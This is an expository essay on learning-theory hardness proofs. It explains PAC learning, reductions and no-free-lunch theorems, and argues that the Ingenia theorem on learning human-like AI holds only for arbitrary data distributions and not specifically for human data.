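# Do proofs that learning is hard on every data distribution apply to learners trained on human data?

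## What does a proof that learning is hard say?

Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies which rules a computer can learn from examples, how many examples it needs and how long the computation takes. Many of its results show, under standard assumptions, that no fast method exists for learning some family of rules. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) presented a result of this kind, the Ingenia theorem, which states that building a human-like system by learning from human behaviour is computationally intractable. They concluded that any system engineers produce in the next few decades will be at best a decoy. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objected that the proof concerns learning from arbitrary data, whereas human behaviour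 is one highly structured source of data. Defenders of the theorem hold that the general framing is the right one. Judging between them requires knowing what a hardness proof rules out, which requires some definitions.

### A learner, a rule and a source of examples

There are sixteen strings of four bits, such as 1001. The *target function* is the rule that gives each string its correct label, 0 or 1. It might be "label 1 if the first bit is 1 and the third bit is 0, otherwise label 0". A *learner* is an algorithm that takes examples, here strings with their correct labels, and outputs a program that predicts the labels of new strings. The learner is not given the target function, but its designer knows which family of functions the target comes from, called the *concept class*. In this example, the class is all "AND rules" on four bits. For each bit, an AND rule requires a 1, requires a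 0 or ignores the bit, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules.

The *data distribution* is the probability of each string turning up. All sixteen strings might be equally likely, or 1001 might make up nine tenths of what the learner receives. (In the dispute over human-like AI, the distribution covers pairs of a situation and what a person does in it.) The *error* of the learner's program is the probability that it mislabels a string drawn from this distribution. A program can therefore be wrong about half of all possible strings and still have a tiny error, if those strings hardly ever occur.

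A simple learner for AND rules starts with a list of all eight possible conditions, such as "first bit is 1" and "first bit is 0". Whenever it sees a string with label 1, it removes every condition that the string doesn't satisfy. After 1001, four conditions are left. If 1100 comes next, also with label 1, only "first bit is 1" and "third bit is 0" remain, and together they are the target. The learner never removes a condition that belongs to the target, so its only possible error is answering 0 when the correct label is 1.

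Two examples were enough here because the learner's design allows only AND rules. The sixteen strings can be labelled in 65,536 ways, and 16,384 of those agree with both examples. A built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the same examples is called an *inductive bias*, and no learner can predict anything about unseen cases without one. Guerzhoy's example from practice is the convolutional network, an image-recognition architecture whose bias suits natural images particularly well.

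### Valiant's definition

The standard definition of successful learning goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Computer scientists now call it PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that the output program's error may be at most ε, the accuracy parameter. "Probably" allows the error to exceed ε with probability at most δ, the confidence parameter, since any learner can draw an unrepresentative batch of examples.

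Valiant's original version looks a little different. He used a single number h, with 1/h serving as the limit for both error and failure, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. His learner received only positive examples, and could also put strings of its own to an "oracle" that answered whether they fitted the concept. He also required programs that never answer yes wrongly, as the AND-rule learner's programs never do. Later textbooks mostly use labelled examples of both kinds and allow errors in both directions. The scope of the promise has stayed the same, and it is what matters for the dispute:

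> There is one learner that, for every target function in the class and every data distribution, runs in time polynomial in the problem size, 1/ε and 1/δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ outputs a program with error at most ε.

Theorists call such a guarantee *distribution-free*. It sounds like a lot to ask, but the AND-rule learner meets it. Suppose a superfluous condition is still on the list. It does harm only when a string comes along that breaks it and deserves the label 1. If such strings are common, the learner will soon receive one and strike the condition out; if they are rare, keeping the condition costs little. For strings of n bits there are 2n conditions. One that causes more than ε/2n of error survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε/2n)^m, and adding up over all the conditions gives a sufficient number of examples:

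m = (2n/ε) × (ln 2n + ln 1/δ)

For strings of 100 bits, with ε at 10% and δ at 5%, that comes to about 16,600 examples, out of roughly 10^30 possible strings. The argument holds no matter which strings are common. Valiant proved the same for a wider class of targets, those that are an AND of clauses, each an OR of a limited number of conditions.

### The same sentence, negated

To say that a concept class is hard to learn, in this model, is to deny the sentence above. Denying it flips each "there is" into "for every" and the other way round:

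> For every efficient learner there is some target function in the class and some data distribution on which it fails.

In symbols, "∃ learner ∀ target ∀ distribution" has become "∀ learner ∃ target ∃ distribution". The learner now comes first, so the bad distribution may depend on it, and a distribution that is too hard for one learner may be easy for another. The bad distribution may also depend on the number of examples. Sutherland (2024) makes this point about a closely related theorem in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia. With more data, the learner may succeed on that distribution, but some other distribution will still be too hard.

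Hardness in this sense does not make every distribution hard, either. Sutherland's example is a distribution in which the response to any input is "banana please", which a learner can pick up at once. We therefore can't tell from a theorem of this form alone whether a particular distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown human data to be intractable to learn from, but that he has not shown the data to be tractable either.

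### Too few examples or too much computation

A learner can fail for two reasons. One is that the examples do not contain enough information. If the concept class contains all 65,536 rules on four-bit strings, instead of only the AND rules, the labels of eight strings reveal nothing about the labels of the other eight. Even a learner with unlimited computing power could only guess them.

The *VC dimension* of a class measures this. It is the largest number of inputs that the class's rules can label in every possible way. For the class of all rules on four bits it is 16. For AND rules on four bits it is at most six, because seven strings have 128 possible labellings and there are only 81 rules. Write d for the VC dimension. Sutherland proves a "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any learner given d/2 examples or fewer, there is a distribution on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error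 of 1/8 or more. With a larger number m of examples, there is still a distribution on which the learner has a better than 1% chance of an error above (d − 1)/(32m). So the number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to d. For the class of all rules on n bits, d is 2^n, which is already hopeless at n = 100.

The other reason learning can be hard is that finding a program that fits the examples may take too long, even when the examples determine the target well enough. This can happen with rules that a reasonably small circuit, a network of logic gates, can compute. Blanc, Koch and colleagues note in *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* that circuits of size s have a VC dimension of roughly s, so a moderate number of examples is enough and the only possible barrier is computational. A learner with unlimited time could try every circuit of size s until one fitted, but the number of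 circuits grows exponentially with s.

The Ingenia theorem is about computation. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who has perfect samples of human behaviour and can use any learning method, present or future, to find a program of limited length. They set out to prove that the search is too slow.

### Polynomial time and NP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. An algorithm is "too slow" if it doesn't run in polynomial time, and a problem is *tractable* if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it. With n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, and one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

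P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as sorting a list (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026). NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. The usual example is Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026). A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP.

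Like a Sudoku solution, a small circuit that fits a set of examples is easy to check, because anyone can run it on the examples and see whether it gets them right. So if finding solutions were as easy as checking them, learning would be easy too. Blanc and colleagues, crediting Valiant, state this condition as RP = NP. RP is the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve using coin flips, with a small risk of missing a solution that exists. If RP = NP, every class of polynomial-size circuits is efficiently learnable. Any proof that such a class is computationally hard to learn must therefore either assume that RP and NP differ (or something stronger) or prove that they differ.

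Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody had publicly settled the question by 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin reported on it. It may be settled soon. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that theorists had regarded this version as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Basu and Sabin quote his feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would strengthen the support for the hardness theorems of learning theory without changing their quantifiers.

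### Proof by reduction

The standard way to show that a problem B is hard is a *reduction*. A theorist takes a problem A that is already known to be hard and shows how any fast method for B could be used to solve A quickly. If A has no fast method, B cannot have one either.

For learning, let problem A be to decide whether any rule made of three AND rules joined by OR fits a given list of labelled strings, which is NP-hard. Let problem B be PAC learning of such rules, where the learner must state its answer in the same three-part form. To solve A for a list of ten different strings, we give each string probability 1/10 and ask the learner for an error below 1/20. A mistake on even one string would add 1/10 to the error, so a rule that meets this target must fit all ten. We then run the learner a few times and check each output against the list. If a fitting rule exists, the learner will almost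 certainly find one, so if no output fits, there is almost certainly no such rule. A fast learner would therefore give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem.

The theorist built the distribution in this argument from the puzzle rather than taking it from a natural source of data. The argument requires a learner that succeeds on distributions of that sort, so a learner that worked only on, say, photographs would be no use for it.

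The conclusion also depends on the form in which the learner must answer. Any OR of three AND rules can be rewritten as an AND of three-way ORs, which belongs to a class that Valiant proved learnable. If the learner may answer in that form, the same target functions are no longer hard to learn.

### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness describes the *worst case*. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast method solves every instance of it (assuming P ≠ NP), but a particular instance may still be easy. Guerzhoy uses SAT as a comparison. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. It is NP-hard, yet formulas whose clauses contain at most two variables each (2-SAT) are easy. Someone who called a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-hard would still have to show that the formula is not one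 of the easy ones. *Average-case* difficulty, by contrast, is difficulty on instances drawn from a stated distribution.

PAC learning combines average-case and worst-case requirements. The error is an average over inputs, so a learner may do badly on rare ones. But the guarantee must hold for every target function in the class and every data distribution, so it is not a statement about typical data, even though its definition uses probabilities.

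Theorists have loosened the requirement in several ways. In *distribution-specific* learning, the learner has to succeed on only one named input distribution, often the uniform one, where all strings are equally likely. Blanc and colleagues consider that too artificial, because the features of real inputs are correlated, unlike uniform bits. An intermediate requirement is success on every *samplable* distribution, one from which an efficient program can draw examples. They trace this requirement to Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton in 1993. Standard PAC learning is stricter because it also includes distributions that can't be sampled in polynomial time.

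Human behaviour is plausibly samplable. Blanc and colleagues note that all distributions that occur in practice are samplable if the strong Church–Turing thesis holds, which is roughly the view that ordinary computers can efficiently imitate any physical process. But many samplable distributions look nothing like human behaviour. Guerzhoy mentions some that often produce syntactically invalid strings that people would be unlikely to write.

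A further relaxation is to draw the target function at random too, so that the learner has to handle only typical targets. Blum and colleagues proved that every concept class is then learnable on samplable distributions if one-way functions do not exist.

### Hardness from cryptography

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, because the multiplication is fast and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the factors. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to construct a *pseudorandom function*, which has a secret key and can be computed efficiently with it. No efficient observer without the key can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random function.

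Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn almost by definition. Anyone with a learner that predicted their outputs on new inputs noticeably better than chance could use it to tell them apart from random functions, whose outputs nobody can predict. Valiant made the same point about ciphers in 1984. If an encryption scheme withstands an attacker who can choose messages and see their encryptions, no efficient learner can learn the encrypting function from examples, even though a small circuit computes it. He called this "circumstantial evidence" that the class of all functions with polynomial-size circuits is not learnable.

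This route needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A cipher has to be hard to break when its key is drawn at random, which is average-case hardness, and a problem can be hard in the worst case without being hard on average. Basu and Sabin note that even if P ≠ NP, AI could still find shortcuts through the mathematics on which current encryption depends. The stronger assumption also gives a stronger conclusion, because the learner fails on typical members of the class rather than on one specially constructed target. Guerzhoy names cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input irreversibly, as a samplable source of unlearnable data, but notes that nobody has shown that such data arises naturally in human behaviour.

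## Where does the proof that human-like AI is unlearnable rely on all distributions?

Van Rooij and colleagues prove the Ingenia theorem by reduction. They start from a decision problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no fast solution under standard assumptions, and show that a fast method for their own problem, AI-by-Learning, would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Nearly all of this is ordinary complexity theory and holds up. The dispute is about one step, where they replace samples of human behaviour with samples from any source.

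### AI-by-Learning

Dr. Ingenia is the imagined engineer who has perfect samples and can use any learning method. The samples come from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviours people may show in them. Dr. Ingenia must find an algorithm whose behaviour approximately matches D.

To make this precise, van Rooij and colleagues write each situation as a string s of n bits and each behaviour as a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. The formal problem then runs roughly as follows:

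> The engineer receives a number K and can sample from a distribution D. The engineer must find a program, no longer than K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies
>
> Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where s is a situation drawn from D.

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. If people might show 64 out of 1,024 possible behaviours, it is 6.25%. Unlike in Valiant's definition, ε is now a margin over chance and δ is a probability of success. Both may be very small, as long as they are *non-negligible*, which means that for large n they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed power d. With situations of 1,000 bits and d = 1, the program has to beat chance by a tenth of a percentage point in one attempt out of a thousand.

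K is the memory available for the finished program. If the engineer buys more, the result is a new problem with a larger K. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow the assumption that every candidate algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty is in finding the program, not running it. They grant that a suitable algorithm exists because they accept, for the sake of argument, that human cognition is a form of computation.

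### Perfect-vs-Chance

In the other problem, the inputs are strings x of n bits, each with a one-bit label y. The solver can sample from their distribution, receives a size limit k, and has a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most k predicts the label with probability 1.
- **Chance:** no program of size at most k, however slow, predicts the label with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

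The solver has to say which of the two cases holds. For n = 1,000 and γ = 1/2, the second case allows an advantage of about three in ten billion over coin-flipping. The two cases are not easy to distinguish, even though they are far apart.

The proof can start from Perfect-vs-Chance even though, as van Rooij and colleagues admit, that problem has "no special connection to human cognition". A reduction may start from any hard problem, however artificial, as long as it produces genuine instances of the problem it is meant to prove hard.

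Suppose somebody has a fast learner for AI-by-Learning. To decide an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, we treat the strings x as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is 1/2. We set K equal to k, let the learner sample from the given distribution, and test the program it returns on fresh samples. We do this many times and keep the best program. We answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.

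If the true answer is "chance", no program within the size limit can pass the test, so it doesn't matter what the learner returns. If the true answer is "perfect", a suitable program exists and the learner will find a passable one in some of its runs. With n = 100 and δ and ε both at 1/100, the probability that all of 500 runs fail is below 1%. About 220,000 fresh samples per run are enough to tell a success rate of 51% from one of 50%, with less than a 1% risk of a mistake anywhere in the 500 tests. The number of runs and the number of samples both grow polynomially with n.

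The size limit must be measured the same way in both problems, because a short program may correspond to a much larger logic circuit. For a learner that writes its answers in an ordinary programming language, the argument holds without changes.

### The step from people to puzzles

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the learner as a device for learning from human behaviour. But their procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance begins with "Take an arbitrary instance for Perfect-vs-Chance" and gives the learner that instance's data. They have not assumed that the learner works on such data. If it works only on data from people, it may well return useless programs here. The procedure will then answer "chance" when the right answer is "perfect", so it does not solve the hard problem and no contradiction follows.

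So the contradiction requires a learner that works on every distribution that could occur in Perfect-vs-Chance. According to the paper's appendix, as quoted in Guerzhoy's critique, the mechanism has to learn "regardless of the distribution". The formal definition of AI-by-Learning is consistent with this, since it mentions only "a distribution D" and places no condition on where D comes from. Only the informal definition and the conclusions about human-like AI refer to people.

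### The distributions behind the hardness result

The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which settled a question about learning short programs that had been open for three decades. The proof starts from the problem of satisfying a logical formula that contains AND and OR but no NOT, using as few true variables as possible. Setting every variable to true satisfies such a formula if any assignment does, but finding even a rough approximation to the smallest number of true variables is NP-hard.

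Hirahara turns the formula into a source of labelled examples. He imagines one party for each variable and gives each party a key, a random string that stays the same for all examples. To produce an example, he chooses the label by flipping a coin and splits it into shares, one per party, using a *secret-sharing scheme*. A group of parties can reconstruct the label from their shares if setting the group's variables to true satisfies the formula. Any other group learns nothing about the label.

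For the formula "(p1 AND p2) OR p3", party 3 can receive the label itself as its share. Party 1 receives a fresh random bit, and party 2 receives a bit that indicates whether party 1's bit differs from the label. Parties 1 and 2 can work out the label together, but neither can alone.

Each share in the example is masked with the party's key and a fresh random string. The share is flipped if the key and the string both have a 1 in an odd number of places, and is left unchanged otherwise. If the key is 1011 and the string is 1100, both have a 1 only in the first place, so the share is flipped. The input x consists of all the random strings and all the masked shares. Anyone with the key can undo the mask, but without it the masked share looks like another coin flip.

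A program that predicts the labels must therefore contain the keys of a group that can reconstruct them. In the small example, a program with key 3 works, as does a longer one with keys 1 and 2. Random keys can't be compressed, so the length of the shortest successful program is roughly the length of a key times the size of the smallest sufficient group. A program too short to hold enough keys does practically no better than guessing, even with unlimited running time. Anyone who could tell whether a short successful program exists could therefore solve the puzzle about the formula.

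These distributions are samplable. Hirahara represents each one by a circuit that turns random bits into examples, and the problem stays hard even if the solver can inspect the circuit. But the distributions describe people very poorly, because the input is a long string that looks like noise and the label is a random bit related to the input only through keys the learner has never seen.

### How much the size limit matters

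Hirahara remarks that in his construction it is easy to find *some* program that fits the examples, which also bears on the claim about AI. One can compute the label by checking whether a certain subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. For inputs of 10,000 bits there are 10,000 unknowns, because each bit is either in the subset or out of it. Each example supplies one equation, and Gaussian elimination, the method for simultaneous equations that students learn at school, solves these equations. A modest multiple of 10,000 examples is enough to predict new labels well.

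The program that Gaussian elimination finds may be far longer than the shortest one, and only the shortest one is hard to find. An engineer with extra memory could therefore learn to predict the data that the proof of the Ingenia theorem depends on. In the reduction, the engineer has no extra memory, because K equals the threshold k. Hirahara's result still holds for programs that exceed the threshold by a factor that grows slowly with n, but that margin is too small to include the program that Gaussian elimination finds.

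This is hard to reconcile with how van Rooij and colleagues interpret K. They write that engineers who expect to reach human-like AI implicitly assume that their approach works for larger and larger memories. But on these distributions, larger memories make the problem easy. The proof also doesn't support their remark that scaling up would consume an astronomical number of samples. A number of examples proportional to the size limit is enough to determine whether a short program exists, and the obstacle is the time it takes to work out the answer.

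Using a pseudorandom function to produce the labels avoids this difficulty and preserves the general conclusion, because no efficient learner can predict such labels, whatever the length of its program. This requires one-way functions to exist, which is a stronger assumption than Hirahara's result needs. That result assumes only that some NP problems have no fast randomised algorithm. The larger gap remains, because pseudorandom functions are no closer to human behaviour than secret shares are.

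### One symbol with two meanings

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, puts the problem down to notation. In the paper, D stands both for the distribution of human behaviour and for an arbitrary distribution. (*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had carried the theorem, published the critique in 2026.)

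Guerzhoy argues that both readings have a problem. If D is arbitrary, the proof can go through, but "AI-by-Learning" is then a misleading name for the general problem of learning a function from examples. Researchers have known since Valiant's work that some functions are unlearnable in this general sense. If D is the distribution of human behaviour, the name fits, but nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that version of the problem. Guerzhoy adds that we can rule out a great many distributions in advance when the data comes from humans. Data on human chess moves, for example, would have to reflect the rules of chess.

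The charge is correct. The proof has no premise linking people to arbitrary distributions, and without one the theorem has no consequence for human data in particular. One could reply that D was always meant to be arbitrary, and van Rooij and colleagues do emphasise that human intelligence is general enough "to solve arbitrary new problems", but that would be an argument for adding the missing premise.

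Applying the theorem's success condition to people also shows that the theorem, as it stands, cannot be about human behaviour. Suppose that the situations are questions and the behaviours are replies of 100 characters, made up of 26 letters and the space. There are about 10^143 such strings, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if a person might give any of 10^60 different replies to a question, a reply chosen at random would be one of them with probability 10^−83. A program that ignores the question and always replies "I don't know", followed by spaces, does far better than chance, because people say that in answer to all sorts of questions. The program is also very short, and finding it takes no samples.

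The calculation depends on how one encodes behaviour. If there were only two possible behaviours and they were equally common, a constant reply would do no better than chance. But the encoding used here is natural, and under it AI-by-Learning is trivial for human data, so the problem's intractability must come from other distributions.

Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard so low on purpose, since a hardness result is stronger if it rules out even slight success. They then assert that the AI systems produced in practice "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". Taken literally, that is false of any chatbot that answers questions in grammatical sentences. No current system meets the standard on every distribution, and no efficient learner can if the theorem is right. Whether current systems deviate substantially from human behaviour is a separate question that has to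 be settled by testing them.

### Substituting photographs for people

If a proof about human behaviour uses no facts about human behaviour, it can be applied to something else. Guerzhoy replaces "human-like AI" with "image recognition on ImageNet" throughout, and the mathematics stays the same. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. The proof would then imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But in 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network that classified them with an accuracy far above chance.

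Van Rooij and colleagues could reply to the ImageNet example by pointing out that intractability concerns how running time grows with n, while ImageNet photographs have a fixed size. They already concede that AI-by-Learning may be solvable in practice for "trivially simple situations". But the 2012 network took in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 1.2 million bits each. If learning is feasible at that n, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be infeasible at the n of everyday human situations.

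This reply doesn't apply if the substitute task is instead to sort images by whether their average brightness is above 128, the middle of the usual scale from 0 to 255. The task makes sense for images of any size, so n can grow without limit. A learner that has been told to use average brightness, but not given the threshold, can average the pixels of each example and set the threshold anywhere between the brightest image labelled "dark" and the darkest one labelled "bright".

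With m examples, the probability that the resulting program has an error above ε is at most 2(1 − ε)^m. The number of examples needed for an error of at most ε, with a failure probability of at most δ (in Valiant's sense of the two symbols), is therefore

m = (1/ε) × ln(2/δ)

For an error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, that is 369 images, however many pixels each has. The running time is proportional to the number of pixels. This family of distributions on pairs of inputs and labels is provably easy to learn at every size, yet the argument for intractability would apply to it word for word if swapping one distribution for another partway through were allowed.

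The two examples show that "no efficient learner handles every D" does not imply "no efficient learner handles this D", and the conclusion about human-like AI depends on that inference. The formal theorem is consistent with both examples. A learner that sorts images by brightness doesn't help with secret shares, so it can exist even if no efficient learner handles every D.

Before there was a theorem, someone in an online forum proposed that designing a general AI from scratch is computationally intractable, citing loose analogies with NP-completeness. One commenter asked why the same reasoning would not rule out search engines, object recognition and chess programs, which already existed. Another pointed out that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, whereas an AI has to deal with some natural distribution of problems. The proposer answered that narrow systems were different because they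 did not have to find patterns in every domain. The exchange contains a recognisable form of the ImageNet objection, although it was about designing an AI rather than learning one from behaviour, and the proposal was presented as a conjecture.

### Whether the result is a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a "lower bound" on the difficulty of the real task. They reason that Dr. Ingenia faces an easier task than any real engineer, because real data is noisy, biased and scraped from the internet, real engineers can't use methods that nobody has invented yet, and real customers expect more than a tiny improvement on chance. They conclude that if the problem is intractable for Dr. Ingenia, it must be at least as hard in practice.

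Guerzhoy's objection about arbitrary distributions also counts against this reasoning, which works only if every difference between the model and reality makes the model easier. The differences that van Rooij and colleagues list do make it easier, but replacing human data with arbitrary data makes it harder. Learning from people is one case of learning from arbitrary sources, and a special case can be much easier than the general problem. For example, no published method lets an ordinary computer factor an arbitrary 600-digit number in a reasonable time, but anyone can factor the number written as 1 followed by 599 zeros.

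A fast learner for all distributions would also be a fast learner for human behaviour, so learning from people is at most as hard as learning from every distribution. Proving that the general problem is hard does not show how much easier the human case is.

The size limit may also make the model harder than reality. An engineer who has room for a program many times longer than necessary has an easier task than one limited to the exact length of the shortest program that works. Perfect samples and a low bar for success do not make up for either difference, because van Rooij and colleagues had already included them in the formal problem they proved hard. One would need a proof that the problem remains hard when restricted to human data, and Guerzhoy notes that this would require, among other things, a rigorous mathematical definition of that data.

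### What the theorem establishes

With the notation sorted out, there is still a theorem. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes it as a proof that some functions whose examples can be sampled in polynomial time are unlearnable for systems like today's language models, given standard assumptions. Nothing in the proof is specific to language models, so one can state it more generally:

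> Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, for every efficient learner and all non-negligible δ and ε, there is a samplable distribution that some efficient program of length at most K predicts perfectly. On that distribution, the learner has a probability below δ(n) of finding a program of length at most K that beats chance by ε(n).

This result is stronger than the statement that unlearnable functions exist. An efficient program can sample the bad distribution, and a perfect, efficient predictor exists for it, yet the learner can't do even slightly better than guessing. Valiant's argument from ciphers had most of these features, but it needed a cryptographic assumption. Hirahara's work needs a weaker assumption, but it limits the length of the program.

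Several of the paper's further conclusions depend on the version about people, so they lose their support too. Van Rooij and colleagues say that however much AI improves, it will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". The theorem implies only that each learner fails on some distribution, which could be one that no human has ever produced. They also argue that nobody can get around the problem by modelling separate capacities, such as language and perception, and then joining the models. If both steps were tractable, they say, modelling the whole of cognition would be tractable too, which would contradict the theorem. But there is no contradiction if the theorem shows only that learning from arbitrary distributions is intractable.

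Van Rooij and colleagues' argument against inevitability is somewhat stronger. They say some AI companies present human-level AI as bound to arrive soon if current methods continue. They reply that such a claim requires a tractable procedure that is sure to find the desired system, and that their theorem excludes one. The theorem excludes a procedure that is sure to work on all data, so an advocate of inevitability can't appeal to the general power of machine learning and has to rely on facts about human data and the learners in use. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable.

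The paper's abstract calls *creating* systems with human-like cognition intractable, which is a broader claim than any about learning. Guerzhoy has a separate argument about claims this broad. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place here, perhaps one we observe only because nobody would be around to observe its absence. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept such an unlikely event. A third option is that the broad claim is false. The formal theorem avoids this difficulty because evolution did not work by fitting a short program to samples of human behaviour.

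## Why can learning not be proved hard for one fixed distribution?

The Ingenia theorem has the form of the first sentence below. A theorem about human data would need the form of the second.

> For every efficient learner, there is a distribution on which it fails.
>
> There is a distribution on which every efficient learner fails.

The two statements are easy to confuse in English. Sutherland's remark that "there is some distribution that every algorithm fails on" reads like the second, although the theorem under discussion is of the first kind. The first does not imply the second, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others.

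The second sentence is in fact false for any distribution whose labels an efficient program can compute.

### A learner that ignores its examples

Suppose a target function on four-bit strings outputs 1 if an odd number of the first, second and fourth bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. One learner for this target ignores its examples and prints a program that adds those three bits and outputs 1 if the sum is odd. The program makes no errors on any distribution of inputs, and the learner runs only as long as it takes to print one line. The learner therefore meets Valiant's definition for the concept class that contains only this target. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, mentions a "trivial successful learner" of this kind, whose only candidate is the right answer.

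Some learner can succeed on a fixed distribution even when the target is complex. Hirahara's secret shares are hard to learn from because the learner lacks the keys. Once the formula and the keys are fixed, there is a learner that has those keys written into it and outputs a program that unmasks the shares. The same is true of a cipher with a fixed key.

The same argument applies to human behaviour if, as van Rooij and colleagues allow, a suitable program of length at most K exists and runs in polynomial time. Some learner is hard-coded to print that program, so AI-by-Learning is formally tractable when restricted to the human data distribution. This conclusion goes further than Guerzhoy, who leaves the question open. His caution is still the better guide in practice, because nobody knows what the hard-coded learner should print.

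### Targets of growing size

"Polynomial time" describes how running time grows with input length, and the toy target covers only four-bit strings, so consider a sequence of targets, one for each length n. Suppose each target labels a string 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in prime-numbered positions. One short program computes this for every n, and a learner can print that program without looking at the examples, so the sequence is as easy to learn as the toy target.

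Writing the answers into the learner stops working if no single program covers all lengths. Suppose that for each length n, the target is a pseudorandom function with a fresh random key. Each target has a small program, but a learner with all the answers written into it would have to contain infinitely many keys. If one-way functions exist, then with probability 1 the keys drawn will make every efficient learner fail. This is because any particular learner does noticeably better than chance on only a tiny fraction of the keys at each large n, and there are only countably many learners.

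There are fixed sequences of distributions on which every learner fails, but they need infinitely many unrelated keys. Even these sequences become easy to learn if the learner can be a different program for each n, as some parts of complexity theory allow. Human behaviour is unlikely to produce such a sequence, because if cognition is one computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument, one program handles situations of every length.

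### A no-free-lunch theorem

Theorists usually avoid the trivial learner by requiring success on a whole class of targets. The class has to be large, because otherwise a learner can store a list of candidates and test each one on the examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* points out that this search is efficient if there are n candidates for problem size n. With 2^n candidates, it takes exponential time.

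The largest class contains every possible labelling of the inputs. By Sutherland's no-free-lunch theorem, if there are more than 2m possible inputs, any learner for this class that receives m examples will, on some distribution, have an error of 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7. The proof needs no assumption about computation.

Suppose we pick any 2m inputs, make them equally likely and choose each one's label by flipping a coin. A learner trained on m examples sees at most m of these inputs. The label of an unseen input is independent of everything the learner has seen, so the learner gets it wrong with probability 1/2. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so the expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

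That figure is an average over all the labellings the coins could have produced. At least one labelling must have an expected error of 1/4 or more, and we take that one as the target. Let p be the probability that the learner's error on this target is 1/8 or more. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the others, so

1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8,

which gives p ≥ 1/7. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, published a version of this proof that a computer has checked line by line.

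The lower bound on error rises as the list of inputs gets longer. With k times as many inputs as examples, the expected error on some target is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), according to an exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning*. For k = 10, the bound is 45%, slightly below the 50% error of random guessing.

For m = 1,000, the bad distribution is a list of 2,000 equally likely strings with effectively random labels. Human data would look like this only if knowing how a person behaved in one situation didn't help predict how anyone would behave in any other.

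Until its last steps, the proof has its quantifiers in the order that a theorem about one distribution would need, because the same process of random labelling is hard for every learner. The target depends on the learner only once we replace the coin flips with one particular labelling. Any such labelling is easy for a learner that has it built in.

### Drawing the target at random

Leaving the target random therefore lets us keep the stronger order. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) defines learning this way. The target function is drawn from a known distribution over functions, the learner receives examples labelled by that function, and the learner's accuracy is averaged over both the new input and the choice of target. A learner with one target written into it gains almost nothing if there are 2^n equally likely targets, because it will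 nearly always have the wrong one. Pseudorandom functions with a random key are hard for every efficient learner to learn in this sense.

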